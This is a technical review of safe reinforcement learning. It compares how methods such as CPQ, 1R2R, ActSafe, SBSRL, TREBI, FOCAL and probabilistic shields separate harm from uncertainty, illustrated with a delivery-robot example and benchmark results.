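$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le l\}\; Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so a value of zero is pessimistic. The policy maximises the reward value using the same filter. The footbridge and the market street both get a value of zero, the footbridge because few robots have crossed it and the market street because many robots have caused trouble there.

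Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost critic becomes "distorted". It overestimates the cost of flagged actions, and the excess spreads to familiar actions near the boundary. The usual Lagrangian update did not work well with this critic in preliminary tests, so they use the critic only as a yes-or-no filter. Anyone who later audits the system can't tell from a predicted cost just above the limit whether the action does harm or is merely unfamiliar.

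CPQ can use a single test for both dangers, with the detector's threshold as the main setting to tune. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the estimated cost of every flagged action above the limit. The proof divides by the action's probability in the records, so it covers rare actions but not actions that never appear there. They also prove that the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit and that its reward is within a bounded distance of the best safe policy's.

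CPQ was tested on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each robot learned from two million recorded steps, half from a policy that respected the limit and half from a higher-reward policy that broke it. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than the two-limit baselines. Sometimes its cost fell below the limit because the detector had mistakenly flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar. The agent then gave up reward to avoid harm that the critic had wrongly estimated.

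### Does it matter where a risk comes from?

CPQ raises the cost of the unknown by an amount chosen for convenience. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) offers a more principled reason for treating the unknown as unsafe, which is that an agent should avoid a bad outcome whether the risk comes from ignorance or from randomness. A pedestrian who will meet the robot on its next trip faces the same 5% risk on the hill road as on the uninspected quarry lane, and has no reason to prefer one. A company that accepted the 5% risk on the lane but refused it on the hill road would be exposing people to a danger it had already judged too great.

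The 1R2R algorithm trains an ensemble of models to represent a range of beliefs about the environment. At each step of a simulated run, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the worst ones more likely. A policy trained on these runs learns to avoid actions whose outcomes vary widely, whether because the environment is random or because the models' predictions differ.

The effect is easiest to see with a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share $q$ of outcomes. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves and value changes in proportion to the next state, then

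$$\text{CVaR}_q = V - \frac{|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}}{q\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the value of the average next state, $K$ is the rate at which value changes with the state, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The standard deviation $\sigma_E$ measures disagreement among the models, and $\sigma_A$ measures randomness in the world. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the formula subtracts about 1.75 times $|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}$.

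A combined score doesn't show how much of a risk more data would remove. An action with $\sigma_E = 4$ and $\sigma_A = 3$ gets the same penalty as one with $\sigma_E = 3$ and $\sigma_A = 4$, since the combined score is 5 for both. Unlimited data would reduce that score to 3 for the first action but only to 4 for the second.

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on simulated robots, HIV drug dosing and a currency trading problem in which the agent must exchange 100 units before a deadline. In the trading problem, 1R2R averaged 64.0 on its worst 10% of runs, compared with 31.4 without the adjustment towards bad outcomes, but its average over all runs was 78.8, compared with 99.7 without the adjustment. Two older methods, ORAAC and CODAC, use one technique to avoid unfamiliar actions and another to avoid random losses. On the worst runs of HIV dosing, they scored 0.5 and 26.7, compared with 53.9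 for 1R2R, though CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R at trading.

These results show that a merged risk can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of merging, because the older methods also lack a learned model of the environment. On some robot datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, 1R2R did much worse than competing methods. For a walking robot under strong random forces, it scored 10.8, against 26.7 for CODAC and 60.2 for a method that ignores risk.

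The argument is strongest for a single decision that nobody can revisit. On the first trip, both routes pose the same risk to a pedestrian, but the company's choices over a year are very different. Over 1,000 trips, the hill road will injure about 50 people. If the company stops using the quarry lane after the first injury, the expected number of injuries there is 0.05, because there is a 95% chance that the gate is sound and every trip is harmless. Inspecting the gate first would reduce that number further.

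1R2R can't represent this difference, because it keeps the agent's beliefs fixed once training data collection ends. Each simulated step draws again from the whole range of models, as if the gate could break or be repaired between trips. This simplification suits an agent that won't learn after deployment. Rigter and colleagues leave to future work a measure that would adjust the aversion to each source separately. They say this might matter if the estimates of either source are poorly calibrated.

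### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent that learns while it operates has to try unfamiliar things, yet it may need to stay within its harm limit from the first episode. Assuming the worst about the unknown then has a clear benefit, because it can give a guarantee. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use uncertainty both to restrict the agent and to direct its exploration. The practical form of their first phase solves

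$$\max_{\pi,\, f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'} C(\pi, f') \le d,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ range over all models that fit the data, and σ is the epistemic uncertainty about the next state. The agent looks for the policy that will teach it most, among those that would meet the harm limit even if the least favourable plausible model were true. More policies pass as it learns. After a set number of episodes it stops seeking information and maximises the ordinary reward under the same constraint.

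For an idealised version of the algorithm, As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the true expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise, well-calibrated confidence intervals and at least one policy that the designers already know is safe. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A variant that relied on the average model incurred costs but ended with a higher reward.

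They also tested agents that work from camera images, where the proof no longer applies directly. During a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, the designers did not penalise unsafe behaviour. Afterwards the agents broke their limits far less than the rival methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

The barely tested footbridge has a higher worst-case rate of harm (0.23) than the market street (0.16), though the footbridge's true rate may well be within the limit. The lower ends of the two confidence intervals would distinguish the routes, but the algorithm doesn't need to compute them. It still has an uncertainty measure for exploration, which a designer could use to partly explain a refusal.

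Searching through every plausible model for the worst case is often impossible in practice. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* avoids the search by adding the uncertainty to the cost at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\, \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

This is the forecast cost of taking action $a$ and then following a cautious backup policy that the designers obtained from a simulator or old records. The weight κ comes from a proof that the forecast is at least as high as the true worst case. Like MOPO's λ, κ can be very large because it includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

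Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to the discounted forecast. If the total reaches the limit $d$, it switches to the backup policy. Suppose the limit for a trip is 1 and the robot has already used 0.3. Ignoring the discount, the robot switches if the next action has an expected cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty supplement of 0.6. It also switches if the expected cost is 0.8 and there is no supplement, because the total is 1.1 in both cases. More data might reduce the supplement in the first case to 0.1 and let the robot proceed, but the total doesn't show whether the switch was due to uncertainty or expected cost.

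This design also simplifies training. In simulation, a run ends whenever the agent would have to switch to the backup policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. A standard algorithm can then maximise reward without handling a constraint. Under assumptions similar to those behind ActSafe, the method keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. If the environment isn't too complex to learn, the method's total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks.

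In the experiments, the agent stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks, where its backup policy came from a slightly wrong model of the environment. A remote-controlled race car then learned on a real track with three tyres as obstacles, making decisions 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of its backup policy and stayed within the limit throughout. The agent may reject safe actions because its model is uncertain, and it can't identify which of these refusals were mistaken, but the proof bounds the reward lost this way by the amount of uncertainty.

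### Concentrating the caution

Raising the predicted cost everywhere has a practical drawback. The agent learns by following differences in predicted cost, and a critic that rates almost everything as dangerous gives it little to follow. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates the probability of failure to keep exploration within bounds. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that such overestimates tend to flatten the cost estimates and stall learning. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, sets the strength of the upward push separately for each recorded action:

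$$\tilde u(s,a) = \log\big(1 + u(s,a)\big) \times \big(1 + \mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s,a) > \bar Q_c\}\big).$$

The score $u$ measures how strongly a single example could change the critic's parameters. It is high where the critic has seen little similar data. $\bar Q_c$ is the average predicted cost in the current batch of examples. An uncertain action therefore gets twice the weight if the critic already predicts an above-average cost for it. The formula combines uncertainty and harm, but it adds little cost to a well-understood action.

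The critic also revises its most uncertain estimates. For each one, it finds the nearest actions with confident predictions, interpolates a cost from them and moves the estimate towards that value. Without this step, the agent earned similar rewards but incurred higher and less stable costs.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal among hazards, with a listed cost threshold of 5. The new critic averaged a cost of 5.05 and a reward of 8.84, compared with 5.28 and 8.65 for the conservative critic. In a task where the car had to press buttons, the new critic earned a higher reward than the conservative critic (6.38 compared with 5.48) but also had a higher cost (6.01 compared with 5.57). Its average cost was below the listed threshold in only two of the six tasks. The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations matches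 the button-task result when the new critic is compared with an agent that has no safety critic.

The evidence about the cost estimates is clearer. In the goal task, the slope of the new method's estimates had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. However, the conservative critic was slightly better at separating safe areas from unsafe ones. The new method also has no guarantee like those of ActSafe or *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

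Its revised estimates also hide ignorance, but in a different way from CPQ's. CPQ gives an unfamiliar action a cost that is probably too high, whereas the Uncertain Safety Critic may give it an ordinary one. If the quarry lane lies between two harmless lanes, the critic may assign it a similarly low cost, although nobody has inspected the gate. A designer who wants to know which estimates are based on real trips has to keep the uncertainty scores from before the revision.

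## How can a learner be given two separate limits, and does it perform better?

The delivery company can keep uncertainty out of its harm estimates by giving uncertainty its own constraint, either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling restricts the robot to routes its model predicts well. A floor makes the robot spend some time on routes the model predicts badly, so that it learns about them. A floor doesn't prevent harm, so it also needs a separate harm limit.

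### A floor that makes the agent explore

Vignola and colleagues use a floor in their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL). It models the world with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to every prediction, small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. Before episode n, the algorithm solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta \;\text{ for } m = 1, \dots, M \quad \text{and} \quad U(\pi, \mu_n) \ge e_n.$$

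$\mu_n$ is the model's average prediction, and each $f_n^m$ is a sampled model, one complete version of how the world might respond to the agent. The margin Δ tightens the cost limit d slightly. $U$ is the sum of the standard deviations along a predicted trip, and $e_n$ is the floor.

In an invented example, the robot must choose one route per episode without randomising. The limit is 0.05, the margin is 0.01, the floor is 0.5, and there are three sampled models.

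| Route | Reward | Cost under each model | Uncertainty | Cost at most 0.04? | Uncertainty at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 6 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Park loop | 5 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Footbridge | 8 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.15 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Market street | 10 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.1 | no | no |

The floor makes the robot take the park loop instead of the canal path, giving up one point of reward to learn something. Several earlier methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. The bonus needs a well-chosen weight, and it keeps encouraging the agent to explore even when the highest-reward policy would teach it enough, whereas the floor has no effect in that case.

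The separation is only partial, because uncertainty also enters the cost limit through the sampled models. The footbridge fails that limit because one of the three models predicts a high rate of harm, and more data might lower that prediction. So in SBSRL, the cost limit still holds the robot back from the unknown, while the separate constraint pushes the robot toward it.

The samples preserve some information that a single pessimistic cost would lose. The market street route exceeds the limit under all three models, while the footbridge route exceeds it under only one. A company that logged all three figures could treat the market street as known harm and the footbridge as undetermined. SBSRL doesn't use this difference and rejects both routes.

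The cost limit becomes more reliable as the company draws more samples. No sample is likely to match the real town exactly, but one that stays within a distance ζ of it everywhere is enough. If each sample has a probability p of being that close, all M of them miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. If p is one in a thousand, the company needs about 4,600 samples to reduce the chance that they all miss to 1%. The margin Δ allows for the remaining difference between the close sample and the real town. It grows in proportion to ζ and to the square of the episode's length. With a larger ζ, the company needs fewer samples, but the larger margin rules out more policies.

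After each episode, the algorithm trims the samples to fit the model's latest confidence intervals. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every policy that meets the sampled limits has a true expected cost of at most d in every episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a known bound on the initial model's error. The limit applies only to the average cost.

### Why only the floor can become impossible to meet

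In SBSRL, only the floor can make the problem unsolvable, so the designer doesn't have to find out which constraint causes this, as is usually necessary in problems with several constraints.

The designers must start with at least one policy, such as the canal path in the example, that is safe by some margin under every model they consider possible. Trimming keeps all the samples inside that initial range of models, and the algorithm sets Δ below that margin. The canal path therefore meets the cost limit under every sample in every episode, as long as the model's confidence intervals contain the truth.

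If the problem has no solution, then every policy that passes the cost limit must have an accumulated uncertainty below the floor. Vignola and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule by setting the floor at

$$e_n = \frac{\varepsilon\, \sigma_w}{2\, G\, T\, \beta_n}.$$

The designers choose ε, the loss of reward they are willing to accept. The noise level is $\sigma_w$, G is the largest possible reward or cost of a single step, T is the number of steps in an episode, and $\beta_n$ is the half-width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations. The error in a policy's predicted reward is provably at most proportional to the policy's accumulated uncertainty, and when that uncertainty is below the floor, the error is at most ε/2. The algorithm then drops the floor and picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. That prediction may be up to ε/2 too high, and the prediction for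 the best policy it could have reached may be up to ε/2 too low, so the chosen policy is at most ε worse than the best one. Under some further conditions on the model, the algorithm makes this choice after a finite number of episodes.

Suppose trips on the park loop reduce its uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.3 and the other figures stay the same. No route now satisfies both constraints, so the robot stops exploring and returns to the canal path.

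The footbridge is still unexplored, although it may be harmless and would earn 8. The guarantee covers only policies that the designers could reach from a starting policy through a continuous series of small changes, with every policy on the way safe by a margin. The footbridge is a separate route, so no such series leads to it. When SBSRL stops, it has learned enough about the policies it can safely try, but those policies may leave out much of the town.

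### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They set a limit of 6 on the pendulum's speed of rotation and 1.5 on the cart's distance from the centre. The algorithm used 30 sampled models, far fewer than the proof would normally require.

Over five runs, the version in the main experiments ended with average rewards of −185.5 on the pendulum and −274.8 on the cart-pole (zero would be perfect in both) and never broke a limit. A variant that drew new models in every episode had similar rewards, but its largest violation on the cart-pole averaged 0.025. When the algorithm checked the cost limit only against the average prediction, it broke the limit in both tasks. This comparison supports accounting for uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty needs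 its own limit.

The comparison with ActSafe is more informative about the floor. Both algorithms sampled their models in the same way, but ActSafe explored for a fixed number of episodes before pursuing reward. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five exploration episodes. The floor made little difference in the first episode because the policy with the highest reward was already informative. When the floor was too high, it became impossible to meet early on, so SBSRL dropped it and behaved as it would have without one.

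The experiments depart from the theory in several ways. The theoretical floor is hard to calculate, so Vignola and colleagues set it by hand and kept it constant. A floor set this way can still end exploration, but nobody knows which ε it corresponds to. The planner also enforced both constraints with classical fixed penalties, which apply only to the amount by which a constraint is violated.

The third test used the race-car set-up from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, in which the car had to reach a target behind some tyres. Harm was measured as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. An ensemble of five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. The system learned an estimate of harm for each network and a separate estimate of accumulated uncertainty, so a designer could read each on its own.

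In each of three repetitions, the car began with 25,000 recorded steps from a cautious driving policy and then learned for 75 episodes. It earned more reward than the cautious policy and stayed within the limit, whereas a version that averaged the cost estimates had higher costs. The safety proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

The same design also stayed within its limits throughout 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks. It earned more reward than the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which increases the predicted cost by a supplement for uncertainty. Both used similar networks and started from the same data. This is mild evidence against the supplement, though the older algorithm also differs by handing control to a backup policy.

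Vignola and colleagues set the floor to zero while these agents learned from records alone, because exploring makes no sense when nobody can collect new data. They note that reversing the inequality would turn the floor into a penalty on exploration, which is a ceiling.

### A ceiling on reliance on the model

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, gave model error a ceiling beside the cost limit. Apart from a further limit on how much the policy may change in one update, their problem is

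$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d_c \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_m)\big] \le d_m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the real world's behaviour P with the model's prediction $P_m$. Nobody can observe P directly, so the algorithm instead uses the average divergence between members of an ensemble.

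This method resembles the two-limit design for the four delivery routes, but its ceilings apply to simulated training data rather than to the routes the agent may take. The agent trains on a mixture of real experience and trips simulated by the model. If α is the share of real experience, D is the ensemble's average disagreement, and $d_m$ is the ceiling, the algorithm raises α until $(1-\alpha)D \le d_m$. With a disagreement of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.2, at least three quarters of the training data must be real. A second ceiling ends each simulated trip once its accumulated disagreement gets too high. Neither ceiling would keep a delivery robot off the footbridge, because both only limit how much the robot learns from a model that predicts the footbridge badly.

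Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that setting the ceiling is unintuitive. They first train the model on a small set of real data and measure its disagreement. The designer then chooses an initial share of real experience, which fixes the ceiling. This is easier than guessing a number, but it makes the ceiling depend on how good the model was at the start.

The tests used simulated robots that had to run without getting too close to walls or other obstacles, or without leaving a corridor. They measured the total penalty each method incurred before it found a policy that met the limit and earned a set reward. On a four-legged robot running between walls, the algorithm's total was about 18,000, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for three methods that learned without a model. On a circular track it was 107,000, compared with at least 1.5 million. The reduction came mostly from needing fewer real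 trips, which any accurate model would make possible. During training, the algorithm kept to the limit slightly less reliably than the other constrained methods.

Zanger and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison by removing the ceilings. They replaced the adjustable share of real data with a fixed one, and the adjustable length of simulated trips with a schedule. The version with both ceilings violated the harm limit less and earned higher final rewards. The ceiling on accumulated disagreement made a clear difference, but the effect of the other was uncertain. This is evidence that an uncertainty ceiling can help a learner meet its harm limit, though the experiment did not include a version that added disagreement to the cost.

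### Staying close to the records

Offline methods, which train an agent only on recorded data, usually limit how far its behaviour may depart from the recorded behaviour. Distance from the data stands in for uncertainty, since a model tends to be reliable where it has examples. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that offline methods that limit expected cost also limit this distance.

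The simplest way to build such an agent is to take an offline method that already stays close to the data and add a penalty for harm, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. BCQ-Lag adds this penalty to BCQ, which considers only actions similar to those in the data. BEAR-Lag adds it to BEAR, which tries to stay within the range of recorded actions without copying how often each one occurred. Both methods therefore limit unfamiliar actions separately from harm.

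Xu and colleagues designed CPQ, which gives unfamiliar actions a harmful score, partly because they believed that these two limits could conflict. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, offer a way to check. Their method, TREBI, works with whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. It looks for a distribution of trajectories that earns the highest reward, keeps every trajectory within the cost limit d, and has a KL divergence of at most ε from the recorded behaviour. They prove that a solution exists if

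$$\Pr\big[C(\tau) \le d\big] \ge e^{-\varepsilon},$$

where the probability refers to trajectories τ under the recorded behaviour.

The smallest change that removes every harmful trajectory is to set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest in proportion. If a share p of the trajectories was acceptable, this produces a divergence of −ln p, so the two limits conflict only when ε is smaller than −ln p. For example, ε must be at least 0.69 if half the trajectories are acceptable, and at least 4.6 if only 1% are. When both limits can be met, the best solution favours the acceptable trajectories with higher rewards.

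The same kind of calculation applies to the earlier example, where the robot had to cut the market street's share of trips from 50% to 30% and use the canal path for the rest. This gives a KL divergence of 0.082 from the records, so any ceiling of 0.082 or more would have allowed the best policy. The rule that allowed a change of only ten percentage points corresponds to a ceiling of 0.020. The conflict that Xu and colleagues describe is therefore real, but in this case it comes from setting the ceiling too low.

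Lin and colleagues' condition is less reassuring when outcomes depend on chance. About 93% of the recorded trips on the two streets forced nobody off the pavement, so the condition holds for any ε above 0.073, even with a limit of zero harm on every trip. But the robot can't choose to have only harmless trips. Lin and colleagues say their formulation is exact only when the same action always has the same result. In other settings, their bound on the error grows with the square root of ε, so a smaller ε also limits how much the robot can plan as if it could count on good luck.

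In practice, TREBI has no setting for ε, the uncertainty ceiling. A generative model learns to produce trajectories like those in the records, and the planner steers it towards higher reward and, whenever a trajectory exceeds the cost limit, towards lower cost. A weight on the reward replaces the ceiling and determines how far the result may drift from the data. An operator can still change the cost limit while the system runs.

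Lin and colleagues ran TREBI for ten days on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for a sample of 29,660 advertisers, each with a target return. TREBI missed the target in 14.7% of cases, compared with 20.8% for CPQ and 22.9% for BCQ-Lag, and it raised total payments by 7.2% relative to BCQ-Lag. Much of that lead may come from the fact that TREBI adapts to each advertiser's target, while CPQ and BCQ-Lag were each trained for a single average target. CPQ missed the target slightly less often than BCQ-Lag, but its total payments were 0.8% lower.

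### The results on a common benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the benchmark that most later papers use. It has records for 38 simulated tasks in three suites. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has similar but shorter tasks, and MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

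The benchmark reports two figures for each task. Normalised reward is the policy's return on a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded return and 1 is the highest. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if this figure is at most 1.

Two recent papers report results for both BCQ-Lag and CPQ. The first row of the table comes from *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which averages over three cost limits and takes some of the older methods' results from the original benchmark. The other rows come from Keswani and colleagues, who use a single strict limit for each suite.

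| Suite and number of tasks | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost | BCQ-Lag safe tasks | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | CPQ safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, three limits (21) | 0.50 | 3.29 | 6 | 0.27 | 2.79 | 7 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, strict limit (9) | 0.52 | 12.58 | 1 | 0.05 | 11.51 | 1 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, strict limit (8) | 0.71 | 10.63 | 0 | 0.32 | 5.28 | 2 |
| MetaDrive, strict limit (9) | 0.59 | 7.48 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 9 |

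Folding does better on the number of safe tasks. Under the strict limits, CPQ is safe on 12 of 26 tasks and BCQ-Lag on one. But CPQ's normalised reward is zero or negative on all 12, so it did no better than the least successful episode in the records. A robot that never left the depot would get similar results. CPQ is also not reliably safe. In one task where a car must press buttons among hazards, CPQ's cost was 40 times the limit, compared with 6.7 times for BCQ-Lag.

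The original results of Liu and colleagues also include BEAR-Lag. On 23 representative tasks, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag were each safe on seven and CPQ on 11. Counting only the tasks where a given method was safe, the median reward was 0.33 for BCQ-Lag, 0.05 for BEAR-Lag and 0.03 for CPQ. BEAR-Lag also keeps its limits separate, yet its median reward was nearly as low as CPQ's, so it is hard to credit the separation for BCQ-Lag's higher rewards.

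Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of all three methods to inaccurate estimates of harm. An estimate slightly too low leaves the agent with almost no penalty for harm, while one that is too high makes it give up reward unnecessarily. A small error matters little when an agent only ranks actions by reward, but it can change the result when the agent has to stay under a threshold. CPQ's deliberate overestimates add to this problem. CPQ was also sensitive to misleading records. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some harmful episodes as low in harm and high in reward, CPQ caused much more harm on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and earned less reward.

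These tables don't show the effect of folding alone, because CPQ and BCQ-Lag differ in other ways. CPQ filters out actions above a fixed cost, BCQ-Lag adjusts a multiplier during training, and the two choose their actions differently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) says that methods like BCQ-Lag are hard to tune and learn unstably. This could explain many of BCQ-Lag's violations even if the two limits don't conflict. None of these papers reports a fair test, in which two agents would have the same cost critic and the same detector for unfamiliar actions. One agent would add the detector's output to the cost, and the other would give it a separate limit.

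### Do the two limits conflict in practice?

The benchmark provides more evidence on Xu and colleagues' claim of a conflict, because it includes agents that only imitate the records. An agent that imitated every recorded episode was safe on six of Liu and colleagues' 23 tasks. BCQ-Lag, which has a cost limit, was safe on only seven. The pull of harmful records could have overwhelmed the limit, but badly estimated costs would have the same effect.

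An agent that imitated only the episodes within the cost limit was safe on 19 of the 23 tasks. So on most of these tasks, a policy can stay close to part of the records and also meet the harm limit. The two limits should be compatible on those tasks under Lin and colleagues' condition, if the ceiling leaves room to drop the harmful episodes. BCQ-Lag's failures therefore don't show that its problem had no solution.

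Deleting the harmful episodes could reduce reward, as it would for a robot that lost its records of the market street, but the loss seems modest on this benchmark. Su and colleagues delete every episode that breaks the limit and train a model to imitate the rest. At each step the model receives the remaining harm budget, which they adjust so that every episode appears to start with the full limit. Their method was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average reward was 0.42, below BCQ-Lag's 0.50 but well above CPQ's 0.27.

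Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, keeps the harmful episodes and was safe on all 26 tasks they tested. It trains one critic for reward and another for hazard, the worst violation still to come. Training improves the reward where the hazard critic predicts that the agent can avoid any violation, and reduces the hazard where it predicts that a violation is unavoidable. In both cases, a separate term pulls the agent towards recorded actions. FOCAL's average reward was 0.47 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.54 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.35 on MetaDrive, higher than CPQ's in every suite and lower than BCQ-Lag's.

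FOCAL handles harm and unfamiliarity with different parts of its training objective, but links them when the agent acts. It generates several candidate actions, discards those that the hazard critic rejects and takes the remaining one with the highest reward. As the predicted hazard rises, it also draws the candidates from a narrower range around its most typical actions. In a test on four tasks, this adjustable range kept harm within the limit on every task, and its reward was at least as high as that of any fixed range that also met the limit. A delivery robot built this way could try unusual manoeuvres on an empty path but would keep to its most practised ones near a crowd.

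## What does a shield do when its model was estimated from data?

The methods described so far build the harm limit into the agent's training, whereas a shield is a separate component that blocks actions which break a formal safety rule, whatever the agent has learned. It is usually computed from that rule and a model. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this separates an agent's safety from its performance, because the rule doesn't depend on the reward. It doesn't by itself separate harm from uncertainty, and a shield whose model was estimated from data has to account for both.

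### The risk of an action

The strictest shields block every action that could ever lead to a violation. A delivery robot under such a shield could hardly move, since any movement near people carries some risk. A probabilistic shield accepts a small chance of violation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

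$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that s' is the next state, and $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy could achieve from there. The shield blocks the action if its risk is above a threshold. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky.

Suppose the rule is that the robot must not force a pedestrian off the pavement, and the threshold is 0.05. Turning into an alley leads to open pavement with probability 0.9 and to a crowd with probability 0.1. The safest policy breaks the rule with probability 0.01 from the open pavement and 0.3 from the crowd. The risk of the turn is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, which is below the threshold, so the shield allows it.

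This calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the turn, but it may not. If a trip offers five crossings, each with a harmless alternative and a 4% chance of a violation, the shield approves each crossing separately. A robot that takes all five will break the rule on 18% of its trips. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is why standard probabilistic shields don't cap the total chance of a violation. To cap it, a shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken.

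### When the probabilities are estimates

The risk calculation also assumes that the transition probabilities are correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) estimated these probabilities by observing other agents, such as the ghosts in a Pac-Man game, counting how often an agent chose each path and dividing by the total. They recommend collecting data until more would change the result little, but the finished model stores only one probability per path, not the number of observations used to estimate it.

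Suppose the robot has gone through an underpass 100 times in tests and broken the rule twice. The point estimate is 2%. Twenty violations in 1,000 trials would give the same estimate, so the shield treats the two records alike. But if the true rate were 6%, which is above the threshold, about 1 in 18 sets of 100 trials would contain two or fewer violations. A model with thousands of transitions will almost certainly contain some errors of this size, and an agent seeking reward is likely to exploit them.

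### From counts to intervals

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each point estimate with an interval. They sample every action in every state of a simulator and count how often each next state follows. If k of N trials led to a given next state, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability runs from l to u, where

$$l = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k,\, N-k+1\right), \qquad u = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k+1,\, N-k\right).$$

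Here $B^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. The upper limit u is the rate at which a count of k or lower has probability τ/2, and the lower limit l is the rate at which a count of k or higher has probability τ/2. If k is 0, then l is 0, and if k equals N, then u is 1.

The table shows four invented records with τ = 0.05. The allowed chance of a violation, p, is 5% in every row, and each route counts as a single action.

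| Route | Violations | Trials | Interval | Shield on point estimates | Shield on intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 0 | 10 | 0–31% | allows | blocks |
| Underpass, early | 2 | 100 | 0.24–7.04% | allows | blocks |
| Underpass, later | 20 | 1,000 | 1.23–3.07% | allows | allows |
| Market street | 120 | 1,000 | 10–14% | blocks | blocks |

The underpass becomes available after 1,000 trials although its observed rate and p are unchanged.

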